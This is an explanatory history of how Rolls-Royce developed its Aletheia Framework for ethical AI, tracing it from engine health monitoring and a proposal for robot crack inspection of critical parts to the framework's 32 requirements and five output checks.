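# How Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework grew out of the company's own use of AI

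## Rolls-Royce's use of AI up to 2019

The Aletheia Framework is a one-page checklist of 32 requirements for deciding whether a use of artificial intelligence (AI) is ethical and for checking that its outputs stay trustworthy once the AI is in use. The British engine maker Rolls-Royce published it for free in December 2020. The company first wrote it for its own use, after a proposal to have robots inspect critical engine parts, because it needed to show that such inspections would be sound (Rolls-Royce, 2020).

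By then Rolls-Royce had about twenty years' experience with AI in a different job, engine health monitoring. This service analyses sensor readings from engines in use to predict when they will need maintenance. Many airlines pay for engine support by the flying hour, under contracts that Rolls-Royce sells as TotalCare, and leave the repairs to the engine maker. Under these contracts, an unexpected repair costs Rolls-Royce money as well as delaying the airline's passengers. Nick Waters, who was the company's chief engineer for monitoring in about 2009, says in *Engine Health Management* that such long-term agreements already covered around half of its civil engines at that time.

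### How engine health monitoring works

Waters used the Trent 900, an engine that powers the Airbus A380, to illustrate the process. About 25 permanent sensors measure shaft speed, turbine gas temperature, pressure at points along the air's path through the engine, and vibration. A magnetic detector in the oil system traps metal debris from worn bearings or gears. Many of the sensors also provide readings for the engine's controls and the pilots' instruments.

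A computer on the aircraft packs the readings into short reports. It takes snapshots during take-off, climb and cruise, and writes a summary at the end of the flight. If something unusual happens, such as a surge (a sudden breakdown of the airflow through the compressor), it adds a report with a brief history of the main readings. The aircraft sends the reports to the ground by radio or satellite during the flight. In Waters's day each report held about three kilobytes, roughly a page of plain text, so the engineers had to choose its contents carefully.

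On the ground, software checked that the readings were valid, corrected them for flying conditions and compared them with the same engine's earlier flights. Part of this software was already made up of neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules written by people. When a reading departed from its trend, a human analyst confirmed the finding before anyone told the airline, because a false alert sends mechanics to work on a healthy engine. Rolls-Royce engineers then worked out the most likely physical cause and how soon the engine should be checked, which might be in several weeks for slow deterioration or within two or three flights for a sudden change.

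By 2020, a reading taken in flight reached an engineer on the ground in three minutes. Rolls-Royce's *Ethical AI in operational practice* gives a typical, routine example, in which a maintenance crew is ready to change an oil filter when the aircraft lands so that the aircraft can leave again on time.

Waters also described a harder case, in which an engine takes in a small object that nicks a blade in the high-pressure compressor. The pilots notice nothing, but the damage spreads over the following flights and would eventually make the engine surge. The damaged compressor is less efficient, so the engine runs hotter for the same thrust, and the turbine temperature rises abruptly between one flight and the next. Engineers can also calculate the compressor's efficiency directly from pressure and temperature readings on either side of it, which reveals smaller changes than the turbine temperature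 does. Because the rotor turns about 12,000 times a minute, losing even a little metal unbalances it and changes the vibration. The engineers infer blade damage from these signs and ask the airline to look inside with a borescope, a thin optical probe. If the damage is slight, a technician may be able to smooth it with the engine still on the wing.

The alert prompts a person to investigate. Waters credited the service with mitigating 75 per cent of potential in-flight events on civil engines in 2008, but he did not explain how the company counted these potential events.

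### From the test bed to live monitoring

In the 1970s, monitoring was done on paper. *Health Management at Rolls-Royce*, a set of company slides (Calhoun, 2009), describes how a flight engineer wrote down readings during cruise and the sheets were posted to the airline's engineering department, where somebody typed them in. Rolls-Royce began its own work on analytics in 1980 with measurements from engine test beds, according to *Trusting artificial intelligence for good*, a September 2020 speech by Warren East, then its chief executive.

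Provost and Nevell's *Data processing system using a kalman filter*, a company patent that goes back to the late 1980s, addresses the difficulty of telling worn engine parts from faulty sensors. If an engine appears to burn more fuel than it should, a part may have worn or the fuel sensor may read high. The patent uses a statistical method to find the most likely combination of worn parts and faulty sensors, given how probable each was beforehand and how precise the measurements are. A single run attributes small amounts of the discrepancy to every candidate, so Provost and Nevell ran the method repeatedly, dropping the least significant candidates each time, and picked the shortest list that still explained the readings. Engineers supplied the links between parts and readings in advance, so the program did not have to discover them.

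Rolls-Royce usually dates its first serious use of AI to 1999, when it began to sell live monitoring to airlines. Its accounts of that service differ on when the data arrived. *Our Artificial Intelligence heritage*, a later company history, says the data came in after the planes landed. But the company's press release *In-flight health checks aid aero-engines maintenance* (July 1999) announced a ten-year contract to monitor the German airline Condor's 13 Boeing 757-300s with data sent during flight to a centre in Derby. The press release is the more reliable source, since it dates from the time and describes a particular contract.

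It is less clear whether the 1999 service counted as AI, because the release mentions only "processing" the data. *Support vector novelty detection applied to jet engine vibration spectra* (Hayton, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2001) describes a program that learned from data what normal engine vibration looked like and scored how far a new reading departed from it. Paul Anuzis, who co-wrote the paper, was chief reliability engineer for Rolls-Royce's civil airlines business by 2004. That year the company was applying the same idea in the Trent 900 programme through a system called QUICK, which combined readings from several sensors to detect departures from an engine's normal running (*Rolls-Royce outlines vision of engine management*, 2004).

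Airlines do not run engines until they break, so examples of real faults are scarce, as Jacobs, Edwards and colleagues noted in 2018 in *Inter-engine variation analysis for health monitoring of aerospace gas turbine engines*. This is a good reason to teach a program what a healthy engine looks like instead of what a fault looks like. Rolls-Royce traditionally relied on algorithms designed by experts, however, and was still moving to machine learning when Ameri, Montana and colleagues described its methods in *Cloud-Enabled Autoencoder-Based Anomaly Detection for Gas Turbine Faults*, a 2026 conference paper from Rolls-Royce and the University of Sheffield. "AI since 1999" is therefore a generous summary of two decades in which the company gradually added learning programs to a large stock of ordinary engineering software.

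### R2 Data Labs

In December 2017, Rolls-Royce announced R2 Data Labs as an "acceleration hub for data innovation", with bases in Britain, the United States, Germany, Singapore, India and New Zealand (Rolls-Royce, 2017). It was set up to develop data applications, some for Rolls-Royce's own design, manufacturing and operations and some to sell to customers as services. Small teams of data specialists worked with staff from the rest of the business, for no more than 90 days at a time according to Rolls-Royce's *Introducing R2 Data Labs*. The same page lists three aims for customers: cheaper operation, more time in service, and better handling of risk and compliance.

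Neil Crockett, Rolls-Royce's chief digital officer, was the first head of R2 Data Labs. PBC Today's *Costain has appointed Neil Crockett as an independent non-executive director* records that he had been the founding chief executive of Digital Catapult, a government-funded innovation body, and held the Rolls-Royce post from 2016 to 2018. East had hired him during a turnaround that followed several profit downgrades. By 20 December 2018 Rolls-Royce was introducing Caroline Gorski as head of the unit, and she still led it when the framework came out two years later. In Rolls-Royce's *The power of collaboration*, she said her early task was to build a network of outside partners, with a target of 500 innovative businesses by the end of 2018. She also stressed that several of her colleagues had long worked with the company's data. The monitoring service was much older than the unit.

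The 2018 study by Jacobs and colleagues, one of whom worked at R2 Data Labs, shows the kind of improvement that was possible. They compared the two engines on one aircraft, which fly through the same air and aim for the same thrust, to check each against the other. Over 18 flights, the existing monitoring had caught an anomaly on flight 15. The new comparison also flagged flights 12, 13 and 16, and the researchers found the same signature when they checked those records by hand. The trial was small, covering only one pair of engines, and the method left diagnosis to people.

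The unit's chief business officer, Andrew Hutson-Smith, said in Computer Weekly's *How artificial intelligence is fuelling engine maintenance innovation at Rolls-Royce* that "there is often a human in the loop" and that the company was aiming for more automation.

### The self-learning system

Between about 2017 and 2020, Rolls-Royce developed a second generation of its monitoring software, called AI 2.0, which compares 26 dimensions of engine data at once. An engineer can spot an odd pair of readings by plotting one against the other, but some faults may appear only in an unusual combination of many readings that each look normal alone. Lee Glazier, who later built the Aletheia Framework, said in a talk reported by TechInformed that such combinations are too complex for people to program into the system. Instead, the software uses 155 existing algorithms and the engineers' knowledge to learn,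 over an engine's first flights, what a good engine looks like, and then alerts an engineer to any departure from that. Glazier gave the talk after the framework's release and said the company had adopted the new system about two years earlier, so its full use may have begun only at the end of the 2010s or just after.

By 2020, Rolls-Royce counted about 3,000 engines under observation in the air at any one time and more than 11,000 connected to the system. Rolls-Royce (2018) expected more than 70 trillion data points a year from its fleet, or about 190 billion a day, whereas East spoke in 2020 of analysing more than 5 million "data parameters" a day. The two figures presumably measure different things, but the company did not explain the units.

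Engineers call a system like AI 2.0 a black box. They can see the sensor readings that go in and the alert that comes out, but they cannot readily follow what happens in between, because no one wrote a rule for turning the readings into an alert.

Such a system can also drift, meaning that its outputs gradually move away from what the company approved. This can happen even if the software stays the same, because engines age, factories change their production and airlines open new routes, until the program's model of a normal engine no longer fits the fleet. Ameri and colleagues estimate that by 2024 only 45 per cent of engines in the fleet would have matched the training data of a model trained in 2018. (Their other figure, a change of about 7 per cent a year, would leave nearer 60 per cent, but the mismatch is large either way.) The program may then flag healthy engines or miss faulty ones,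 and nothing in its code would show that anything had gone wrong.

### Why monitoring was easy to accept

Rolls-Royce could use a black-box system to monitor thousands of engines without first having to prove it safe. According to TechInformed's account of Glazier's talk, monitoring is not safety-critical because engines undergo thorough inspection before they fly and an engineer assesses whatever the system flags. The company had held this view for years. Calhoun told engineers in 2009 that the "product is safe without EHM" (engine health monitoring) and that people decided whether to act on its analysis. Waters also described the service as an addition to the established safety systems, meant to cut costs and avoid disruption.

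Calhoun warned that false alarms undermine credibility, and Rolls-Royce acknowledged that bias or inaccuracy could raise maintenance costs or lead it to scrap very expensive parts. These are commercial losses, and a company can decide for itself how much loss to risk.

Where safety does depend on the result, engineers ask for assurance, which means showing with evidence that a product or process is fit and safe to use. For example, the casing around an engine's fan has to hold the debris if a blade breaks off. Nigel Jackson, Rolls-Royce's head of AI technology, told Computer Weekly that the company models this event on a computer first. The final proof, however, is a real test in which Rolls-Royce releases a blade at full power.

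A turbine disc, the heavy wheel that carries the turbine blades, has no such backup, because the casing cannot be relied on to stop the pieces if the disc bursts at speed. The disc is therefore a critical component, meaning that its failure could endanger the aircraft. Engine makers have traditionally retired such parts after a fixed number of flights. Glazier described a newer method in which AI estimates the stress each part has actually undergone, so that parts under less stress can stay in service longer. "This is a safety critical activity," he said, and it needed approval from regulators, since underestimating the stress would leave a worn part in the engine. Robot inspection of critical components raised the same difficulty, because the AI's verdict would replace an inspection instead of prompting one.

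## The proposal to let robots inspect critical parts, 2019–2020

In September 2020 Rolls-Royce described the proposal to have robots inspect critical components as an "internal assurance challenge". Warren East said the company had been working on it for the past year, which puts the start around autumn 2019. In its descriptions of the proposal, the company does not identify the parts or the factory, explain the inspection method, or give error rates.

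The best clue to the inspection method is an undated interview, UNSW BusinessThink's *Rolls-Royce's Aletheia Framework*, in which Lee Glazier gave "manual inspections in dark rooms" as an example of work that AI should take over. That description fits fluorescent penetrant inspection, the most common way of finding surface cracks in aerospace parts. Rolls-Royce was also funding research into automating this method, although no source connects the research with the framework.

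### How a person looks for cracks

A technician cleans the part and coats it with a fluorescent dye, which seeps into any crack that is open at the surface. After a set time, the technician washes off the excess, dries the part and dusts it with a powder that draws the trapped dye back out. The dye glows under ultraviolet light. Over 90 per cent of metallic aerospace components go through this process at least once during manufacture, according to *Performance Based Modifications of Random Forest to Perform Automated Defect Detection* (Shipway, Huthwaite and colleagues, 2019). Machines have long done much of the cleaning and dyeing, but a person inspects the part for cracks.

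The inspector works in a darkened room and must let their eyes adjust before starting. The US military manual *T.O. 33B-1-1* requires at least five minutes. They then turn the part and scan it area by area. A glowing mark may be a crack, but it may also be a scratch or dye that the wash left behind. Workley (2000), in *Good Practices in Fluorescent Penetrant Inspection*, describes how inspectors decide. They compare the mark with known standards, look at it through a magnifier, or swab it with solvent and see whether dye bleeds out again. The swab test is reliable only once the solvent has dried completely. Newer, environmentally friendlier solvents dry slowly, so an inspector who doesn't wait long enough can get the wrong result.

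The work is repetitive. *Development of Digital NDT Methodology* (Bril, Friesen and Stamoulis, 2025) mentions an engine blade that inspectors receive in batches of 72. Almost all newly made parts are sound. Parts in for overhaul are more varied and more likely to be cracked, but they are also dirtier and more scratched, so more harmless marks glow.

### What a wrong verdict costs

On 6 July 1996, a Delta Air Lines MD-88 was starting its take-off run at Pensacola, Florida, when the hub holding the fan blades of its left engine broke apart. Debris tore into the rear of the cabin and killed two passengers. In *Uncontained Engine Failure Delta Air Lines Flight 1288*, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) traced the accident to a fatigue crack that Delta's penetrant inspection should have found.

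The investigators could not tell whether the inspector had missed a visible mark or whether poor cleaning and drying had kept the dye from showing one. The NTSB listed an incomplete search of the hub and the inspector's low expectation of finding a crack in that model among the possible causes. An earlier inspection at the factory had also failed. Volvo, which made the hub for the engine maker Pratt & Whitney, had damaged the metal while drilling a hole. The factory used a different test that could reveal the damage, but the hole matched none of the inspectors' sample pictures of defects, so Volvo did not reject the hub.

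AVweb's *NTSB Issues Final Report On Southwest 1380 Accident* covers a later fatal engine failure, in which a fan blade had probably cracked before a penetrant inspection in 2012. The inspection missed the crack, and the NTSB could not establish why.

A false rejection costs money. The manufacturer scraps a sound part or pays somebody to examine it again. Shipway and colleagues therefore scored their inspection software with a measure called F2, which favours finding defects over avoiding false alarms:

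F2 = 5TP / (5TP + FP + 4FN)

Here TP is the number of real defects found, FP the number of false alarms and FN the number of defects missed. A missed defect counts four times as much as a false alarm. This weighting is sensible for comparing research programs, but nobody would use it to decide whether a turbine disc is safe.

### Handing the verdict to AI

Rolls-Royce funded research at Imperial College London that aimed to remove people from penetrant inspection as far as possible. This required a way to photograph a part's entire surface, and software to find cracks in the photographs. According to Imperial's description, Rolls-Royce and the University of Manchester were already working on both.

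Naomi Shipway, whose doctorate Rolls-Royce sponsored, worked on the software with colleagues who included Tim Barden of the company's inspection laboratory in Bristol. Because pictures of cracked parts were scarce, they made their own cracks, between 0.1 and 3.4 millimetres long, by repeatedly heating and cooling flat titanium plates. Their first program was a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 decision trees on whether a bright spot is a defect, based on its size, brightness and other features. It found 76 per cent of the defects, with 0.42 false alarms per image. In *Automated defect detection for Fluorescent Penetrant Inspection using Random Forest* (2019), Shipway, Barden and colleagues judged this kind of program about as accurate as a human inspector, which would mean that inspectors also miss many small cracks.

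A neural network did much better, finding 95 per cent of defects. Shipway's 2019 thesis, *Automated defect detection for fluorescent penetrant inspection using machine learning*, gives the false-alarm rate as 0.15, while *Using ResNets to perform automated defect detection for Fluorescent Penetrant Inspection* (Shipway, Huthwaite and colleagues, 2021) gives it as 0.07.

These are good results for a small set of flat plates, but they would not be good enough to run a factory without people. Suppose that one new part in a thousand is cracked, and that the program examines one image of each of 100,000 parts. At the better of the two rates it would find 95 of the 100 cracked parts, pass the other five as sound, and raise about 7,000 false alarms. Someone would have to look at all 7,095 flagged parts or scrap them. (The defect rate is invented for the example. Real parts also have curves, holes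 and edges that trap dye.)

AV&R, a Canadian robotics firm, sells machines that approve good blades automatically and send only suspicious ones to an inspector (Careless, 2020). An inspector who sees only the flagged parts can save a sound part from being scrapped, but cannot catch the more dangerous error, a cracked part that the machine has approved. In early 2020 AV&R was also working with Rolls-Royce Canada on a robot to inspect and repair critical parts, another project with no known link to the framework.

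Automation would remove some of the weaknesses that the NTSB described. A robot can follow the same path over every part, so it does not skip a surface, and software does not tire after many blades. Robots can also keep a record of each inspection, which ordinary penetrant inspection does not. The engine maker GE Aerospace describes inspection robots that log each part's serial number and give every dent or crack a numerical value. If a part fails years later, engineers can check what the robot recorded.

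Other weaknesses would remain. The camera can't photograph a crack that the dye never entered. A program trained mostly on sound parts can become biased towards judging parts sound, much like an inspector who has stopped expecting cracks. A program trained on known defects may also pass an unfamiliar one, as happened with Volvo's sample pictures. Repeating the inspection, which the NTSB recommended as a safeguard, helps less if the same program judges the part each time, because it is likely to repeat its mistake, whereas two people make partly different mistakes.

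By 2021, robots could do the whole inspection in a trial. Harel, Beaudoin-pouliot and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Robot System for Automated Fluorescent Penetrant Indication Inspection with Deep Neural Nets*, describe robots that photographed parts, wiped suspicious spots, waited for the dye to return and then judged the result about as accurately as a person. But Bril and colleagues, who worked with the airline KLM, still intended their software only to assist inspectors, and in 2025 they had not yet put it into use in a maintenance workshop.

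So Rolls-Royce had to find a way to prove that an AI inspector was good enough. An airline or manufacturer can test a human inspector on sample parts with known cracks, and the NTSB wanted more such tests. The same test can show how well a program performs that day, but not whether its performance will drift afterwards.

### Why Rolls-Royce began the work

Rolls-Royce's September 2020 press release presents the framework as a by-product of the inspection problem. In this account, the company was looking for assurance, and outside reviewers then made it realise that its method was new and could be useful elsewhere. In his keynote at the AI Summit in London, the chief executive described the same work as "demonstrating the efficacy of robot inspections" and called it critical to the business. The press release quotes the keynote, so the two are really a single account.

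UNSW BusinessThink's interview with Glazier gives a different reason, saying that Rolls-Royce began the framework "about four years ago" to deal with the ethics of job losses from automation. The wording is the interviewer's, but Glazier went on to talk at length about the people whose jobs would be affected.

These two reasons are broadly compatible. If a robot takes over an inspection, the company has to show that the robot finds the cracks and decide what happens to the inspector. Rolls-Royce's finished checklist, *The Aletheia Framework* (2020), covers both, with requirements on accuracy, jobs and retraining. The accounts differ over which concern came first. The 2020 accounts deserve more weight on this point because they date from the time, although a company announcing a technical breakthrough had an obvious reason to discuss proof of accuracy before redundancies.

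A third version is harder to reconcile with the others. In the talk reported by TechInformed, Glazier traced the framework to engine data and the need to satisfy regulators about AI that estimates wear. The report does not mention robot inspection. Rolls-Royce's 2020 page on AI in its operations may explain the difference, because it describes checks developed for engine health monitoring that the company was extending to manufacturing and robot inspection. The inspection proposal therefore probably led the company to turn existing checks into a general framework, whereas the press release implies that all the checks originated with the proposal. Rolls-Royce's *Our AI ethics breakthrough stems from our strong safety culture* credits the company's safety culture, which may well be true but does not explain why the work began when it did.

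It is also unclear how developed the robots were. In September 2020, East spoke of "reaching a solution". Three months later, in Rolls-Royce's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Caroline Gorski said that the company was "now developing" AI to inspect critical components. The solution was evidently a way of justifying such a system, which was still unfinished.

### The unions and the inspectors' jobs

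Gorski told a Chatham House panel, after the framework's release, that the company's trade union was one of the first groups it brought in and was involved "right from the very beginning". She said the union had helped Rolls-Royce work out how to assess the effects of AI on its staff. In September 2020, East had described the union's role more modestly, saying that the company had "taken our union representatives in the UK through the work" and that they had responded well.

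The accounts differ on whether Rolls-Royce took the union through the framework or wrote it with them. Both could have happened, at different stages. Glazier's biography for an OECD event supports Gorski's version, listing the trades unions among his collaborators. But all of these accounts come from Rolls-Royce, and none of them names the union or identifies anything it changed in the framework. No account from a union has come to light.

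The talks took place in a year when many Rolls-Royce jobs were at risk. On 20 May 2020 the company announced that it expected to cut at least 9,000 of its 52,000 jobs, mostly in civil aerospace, and that it would consult the unions. It blamed the collapse in flying during the Covid-19 pandemic and did not mention automation. Anyone who heard that September that robots might take over inspections would still have had the cuts in mind. To reassure people, East cited a World Economic Forum forecast that AI-enabled automation would create nearly twice as many jobs as it destroyed by 2022. Workers who inspected parts for cracks in Derby or Bristol could learn little about their own prospects from a forecast of that kind.

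Glazier argued that when AI can do an unpleasant or risky job as well as a person, it is less ethical to leave the person in it. "If you can have AI do that job, you should," he said. He added that Rolls-Royce had shown that AI could inspect parts as well as people could, and in some cases better, and that the inspectors would move to more humane and valuable work.

The argument depends heavily on that last promise, because an inspector who leaves the dark room gains from moving to a better job but not from being made redundant. Glazier did not say how many people were affected, what jobs they moved to or whether they wanted to go. Gorski was more guarded at Chatham House, where she described the company's responsibility as "partly about where we have an opportunity to reskill". She also spoke of AI as augmenting skilled staff, which is a different plan from having it do their job. The company's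 later worked example, on a borescope tool, does not show what happens to displaced staff, because Rolls-Royce reported no change in staffing there.

Glazier also did not consider improving the work itself, for instance by shortening the sessions in the dark. The NTSB had asked in the 1990s for research into how long an inspector can work before performance drops. Passenger safety is the stronger argument for automation. If AI finds more cracks than inspectors do, that is a reason to use it even where inspectors like their jobs. If it finds fewer, making inspectors more comfortable does not justify the change. Rolls-Royce has not published error rates that would show whether AI finds more cracks or fewer.

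### The speech software

Rolls-Royce has named one other project as an influence on the framework, its work on speech software for people with motor neurone disease. The disease gradually destroys the nerves that control muscles, and many people who have it lose the ability to speak. A Rolls-Royce employee with personal experience of the disease prompted the company to start the project. According to the December 2020 press release, the software uses AI to learn a person's voice, favourite phrases and emotional inflections, so that they can reply quickly in conversation and still sound like themselves.

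The release lists this project among the AI projects that "fed into" the framework and says the decision to publish came shortly after a breakthrough in the software. It does not say which requirements came from the project. The most likely are those on personal data, because recordings of people's voices are highly personal, unlike photographs of turbine discs.

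## How the checklist and the five checks were written

Lee Glazier built the Aletheia Framework while he was Rolls-Royce's Head of Service Integrity, leading the company's assurance work on data. In its December 2020 press release, Rolls-Royce credited him with building it. Three months earlier, East had told the AI Summit that Glazier did "a lot of the development work". According to his biographies for OECD and MIT Technology Review events, Glazier worked on it with the unions and with staff from ethics, data science, manufacturing and personnel.

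The framework appears to have been written by Rolls-Royce's assurance staff rather than by R2 Data Labs, the unit that led the company's AI development. Rolls-Royce's *The Aletheia Framework 2.0 FAQ* attributes it to "our assurance experts", and neither of Glazier's biographies places him in the unit. Some of the data scientists who helped him may have worked there, though no account says so. R2 Data Labs did speak for the company on both AI development and assurance. The September 2020 release from Rolls-Royce does not mention Glazier. It says that the unit "spearheaded" the company's AI development, and it quotes the unit's head, Caroline Gorski, on "what we have created". Gorski later presented the framework in public, and Gorski (2021), in *Updated AI ethics toolkit publishing in December*, called it "our AI ethics and trustworthiness toolkit".

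Glazier's job helps explain why the checklist looks much like a quality audit, with numbered requirements, a space for evidence beside each, and a person who signs it off.

### Published principles on one page

Glazier could draw on Rolls-Royce's existing output checks and on many published principles for ethical AI. The company used the checks in engine health monitoring and was carrying them over into manufacturing and robot inspection. It called them "high integrity parallel and independent checks" and offered them as an alternative to explaining what happens inside a black box. The FAQ lists four sources for the principles: the Asilomar AI Principles, which came out of a 2017 conference in California; the EU's ethics guidelines; an article by GoodCorporation, a business-ethics consultancy; and a draft report by the European Parliament's industry committee.

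Each row of the checklist has a context (such as "Loss of skills"), an ethic, and one or more requirements, which the framework calls realisation principles. Many of the ethics are copied almost word for word. "For AI to succeed it must be trusted" comes from GoodCorporation's *Developing an ethical future for AI* (2018) and appears beside 15 of the 32 requirements. The line that AI should be "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" is the Asilomar safety principle, which Conn (2017) quotes in full in *Artificial Intelligence*. Another line comes from a European Commission press release reproduced in DFKI's *EU Commission publishes core requirements for a trusted AI* (2019). The Commission wanted AI to enhance "sustainability and ecological responsibility", but the framework leaves out ecological responsibility, and its requirements use "sustainability" only for whether suppliers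 can stay in business.

The copied lines also suggest when the work began. The framework describes doing good as one of the EU guidelines' five key principles. The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), published that December, has five principles, but the final guidelines of April 2019 have four and omit doing good. Rolls-Royce also cites the committee's draft of the Parliament report, which VPH Institute's *A comprehensive industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics* (2018) dates to 14 November 2018. Parliament adopted a final text the following February, by 572 votes to 54 according to the European Parliament's *Comprehensive European industrial policy on artificial intelligence and robotics*. Both drafts were therefore out of date by autumn 2019, when the company says it took up the inspection problem. Somebody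 at Rolls-Royce may have been collecting principles well before then, or Glazier may simply have worked from old copies.

Glazier exaggerated in telling UNSW BusinessThink that the published guidance "was generally 100 pages long" and that no data scientist would read it all. GoodCorporation lists its article as a three-minute read, and the EU draft's conclusion is on page 29. Rolls-Royce's usual claim that others had supplied the "what" of AI ethics and the company supplied the "how" is also a little unfair to the EU experts, whose draft included an assessment list for putting the principles into practice, along with a warning that trustworthy AI "is not about ticking boxes".

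Glazier's version is much shorter and stricter about proof. The podcast *Ethical, Trustworthy AI, Lee Glazier* describes it as a checklist on one A3 sheet. Glazier told UNSW BusinessThink that he wanted evidence that the project had put each ethic into practice. According to Rolls-Royce, the evidence can be a written explanation, a link to an existing document or even a code library, as long as it satisfies the person who signs off the project. A team can leave out a requirement if it explains why the requirement does not apply.

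So a great deal depends on the person signing. According to the FAQ, the framework "assumes positive intent" and is of little value to anyone who fills it in superficially. Rolls-Royce staff first answer some screening questions, and few projects get as far as the form. Glazier estimated that about 0.1 per cent of projects might have an ethical impact.

### The 32 requirements

Rolls-Royce divided the 2020 version into three areas. Requirements 1 to 9, on social impact, cover benefits, jobs, skills and suppliers. Requirements 10 to 21, on accuracy and trust, cover safety, records, bias and the five checks. Requirements 22 to 32, on governance, cover personal data, export control, computer security and accountability. Many of the requirements would suit any company. Number 30, for example, requires the team to name a business owner who is accountable for what the AI does. Others fit the inspection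 proposal closely, though Rolls-Royce has not said which ones it wrote with inspection in mind.

Three of the requirements concern the inspectors. Under requirement 4, the team must work with personnel staff and employee representatives on a "very early analysis" of how jobs might change and what retraining is possible. Under requirement 5, the same people look for ways to teach affected staff new skills, though neither requirement guarantees anyone a job. Requirement 9 is about skills that could disappear, and whether the company needs to keep them. This is a practical question as well as a social one, because if robots inspect every part for ten years, the factory may have nobody left who can tell a crack from a scratch when the robot's result is unclear.

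Requirement 10 calls for a process failure modes and effects analysis (PFMEA) of hazards to human safety, a method that comes from manufacturing. In a typical PFMEA, engineers go through a process step by step and list how each step could fail. They score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores to decide what to fix first.

Suppose a robot photographs a part too soon, before the powder has drawn the dye out of a crack. Engineers might score this 10 for severity, 2 for likelihood and 9 for difficulty of detection, because the photograph would look like one of a sound part. The total would be 10 × 2 × 9 = 180. A jammed robot arm might happen more often but do little harm and be obvious at once, so it might score 5 × 2 × 1 = 10. (These scores are invented.) The method draws attention to failures that are hard to notice,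 which are the main worry with an AI inspector. Requirement 32 calls for another PFMEA before anyone transfers knowledge from one AI system to another, as when a program trained on blades is used on discs.

Under requirements 11 and 12, the team must record where the algorithms and the training data came from, so that investigators can trace the cause of a later failure. Requirement 13 is to state the "hierarchy of decision making" between human and AI. In an inspection shop, the team would have to state whether an inspector can reject a part that the robot has passed.

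Requirement 14 is to show how much better the AI is than a person, both as a forecast and in practice. It is a good requirement, but a team can answer it with the wrong kind of improvement. Rolls-Royce later published a completed form for its Intelligent Borescope, a tool that helps inspectors examine parts inside an engine. The company answered requirement 14 by saying that the tool cuts processing time by more than 75 per cent, but the form gives no figure to show whether it finds more damage.

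### Too few failures to learn from

Requirement 15 also allows for bias that engineers add on purpose, although most discussions of AI ethics treat bias as something to remove. A program that looks for anomalies may need extra examples of them. If one part in a thousand is cracked, a program that passes every part is right 99.9 per cent of the time but finds no cracks. Engineers can correct this by training the program on data with a far higher share of cracked parts than the factory produces. The program may then flag too many sound parts as cracked, so they also have to test it on a realistic mix.

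Under Requirement 21, the team must state how sparse its training data is and justify relying on the results. Gorski gave the Chatham House panel an extreme case, in which Rolls-Royce had 200 million lines of data and seven failures. She said engineers could train a program on such data either by creating synthetic failures or by reweighting the real ones, and that both methods introduce a deliberate bias.

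Another panellist, the consultant Marie Oldfield, asked how Gorski could know such a program worked. Gorski at first tried to postpone the technical discussion, but when Oldfield pressed her, she said Rolls-Royce had dropped that case because there was too little data.

This was the right decision. Even if the engineers had trained a program entirely on synthetic failures and saved all seven real ones for the test, a perfect score would not have ruled out a program that misses about a third of failures. A program that catches only 65 per cent of failures would still have about a 5 per cent chance of catching all seven (0.65⁷ ≈ 0.05).

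Where there is more real data, Gorski said, the company runs real and synthetic data side by side and checks that they give the same results. Oldfield asked whether this was a closed system, in which engineers test only for problems they already know about. Gorski replied that engines obey known physics and that surprises are rare. When one occurs, such as the ash cloud from an Icelandic volcano, the company adds it to the data. Learning from surprises afterwards is reasonable for a service that advises engineers, but in the inspection of critical parts, the first unfamiliar defect may be the one that causes an accident.

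### The five checks

Requirements 16 to 20 apply once the AI is running. In a hypothetical factory example, a robot inspects a batch of 500 parts, photographing each from 36 angles. About one part in a hundred is cracked.

**The sense check (16).** The system compares the results with what engineers would expect, which in this batch is about five rejected parts. Sixty would suggest a fault in the lighting or the cleaning. Zero would also be suspicious, because fewer than one batch in a hundred would contain no cracked parts. But if the robot rejects four cracked parts and misses one, this check won't catch the error, because four is a normal total.

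**The continuous test (17).** The system regularly processes test data for which engineers have already approved the answers. In the factory, these could be stored photographs of known cracks. For engine monitoring, Glazier told the audience in TechInformed's report that Rolls-Royce re-ran data from half a million flights every 12 minutes and knew the answer to ten decimal places. That is about ten weeks of real flights, 120 times a day. (Gorski described an airline's worth of synthetic data every 16 minutes, so the details may have changed between the two talks.)

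Glazier said it was "almost impossible" for a faulty system to get all ten decimals right. This is convincing for faults in the software, since a corrupted file or the wrong version would almost certainly change the answer. But the test cannot reveal drift that comes from changes in the engines or the factory, because a program that no longer suits the current parts will still give the same answers for the old photographs.

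This test is also somewhat at odds with Rolls-Royce's description of its algorithms as "constantly changing", because a program that learned something new every few minutes would be unlikely to give an identical answer each time. Either the part under test was not learning between runs, or the test measured something that the learning did not affect.

**The independent check (18).** A separate, already approved method assesses the same data. Glazier's example is running the data through different algorithms to see whether they agree. This is the only one of the five checks that can catch a single wrong verdict on a real part when the result looks normal. Its value depends on how independent the second method is, because two programs trained on the same photographs may well miss the same cracks.

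On the borescope form, Rolls-Royce answered this requirement with tests of the program's accuracy and repeatability, a comparison against a benchmark, and tests on new data. These tests are useful, but they do not provide a second opinion on each live inspection. For that, the company relied on the inspector, who approves the AI's findings and makes the final decision.

**The comprehensiveness check (19).** The system counts the assessments, which should total 500 × 36 = 18,000 here. If the total is 17,964, then 36 are missing, the number for one part. A part may never have reached the camera, or 36 photographs may have failed on different parts. The count can't distinguish between these, but it gives staff a reason to hold the batch. This simple check is valuable because a part that nobody has inspected produces no alarm. The borescope tool has a version that warns the inspector if there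 have been fewer checks than components.

**The transmission check (20).** The system checks that data has not changed on its way from one computer to another. The framework suggests a cyclic redundancy check, which works like a remainder in division. Suppose the message is 1,234 and both computers are set to divide by 97. The remainder is 70, so the sender transmits 1,234 and 70. If the message arrives as 1,284, the receiver gets a remainder of 23 instead of 70, which shows that there was an error. Real systems use a binary form of the same idea. The check catches accidental damage to a photograph in transit, but it doesn't detect that a photograph was already blurred when it was sent.

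### Trusting outputs without opening the black box

East presented the five checks as a better approach than "opening the black box", which was where he thought regulation was heading. He objected that opening it would force a company to reveal proprietary work, that a regulator would find the job hard, and that the regulator would see only a snapshot of an algorithm that keeps changing. The five checks avoid these problems because they test outputs and can run every few minutes. East called the process "robust enough for us to completely trust our AI", whether it was sifting job applications or inspecting components.

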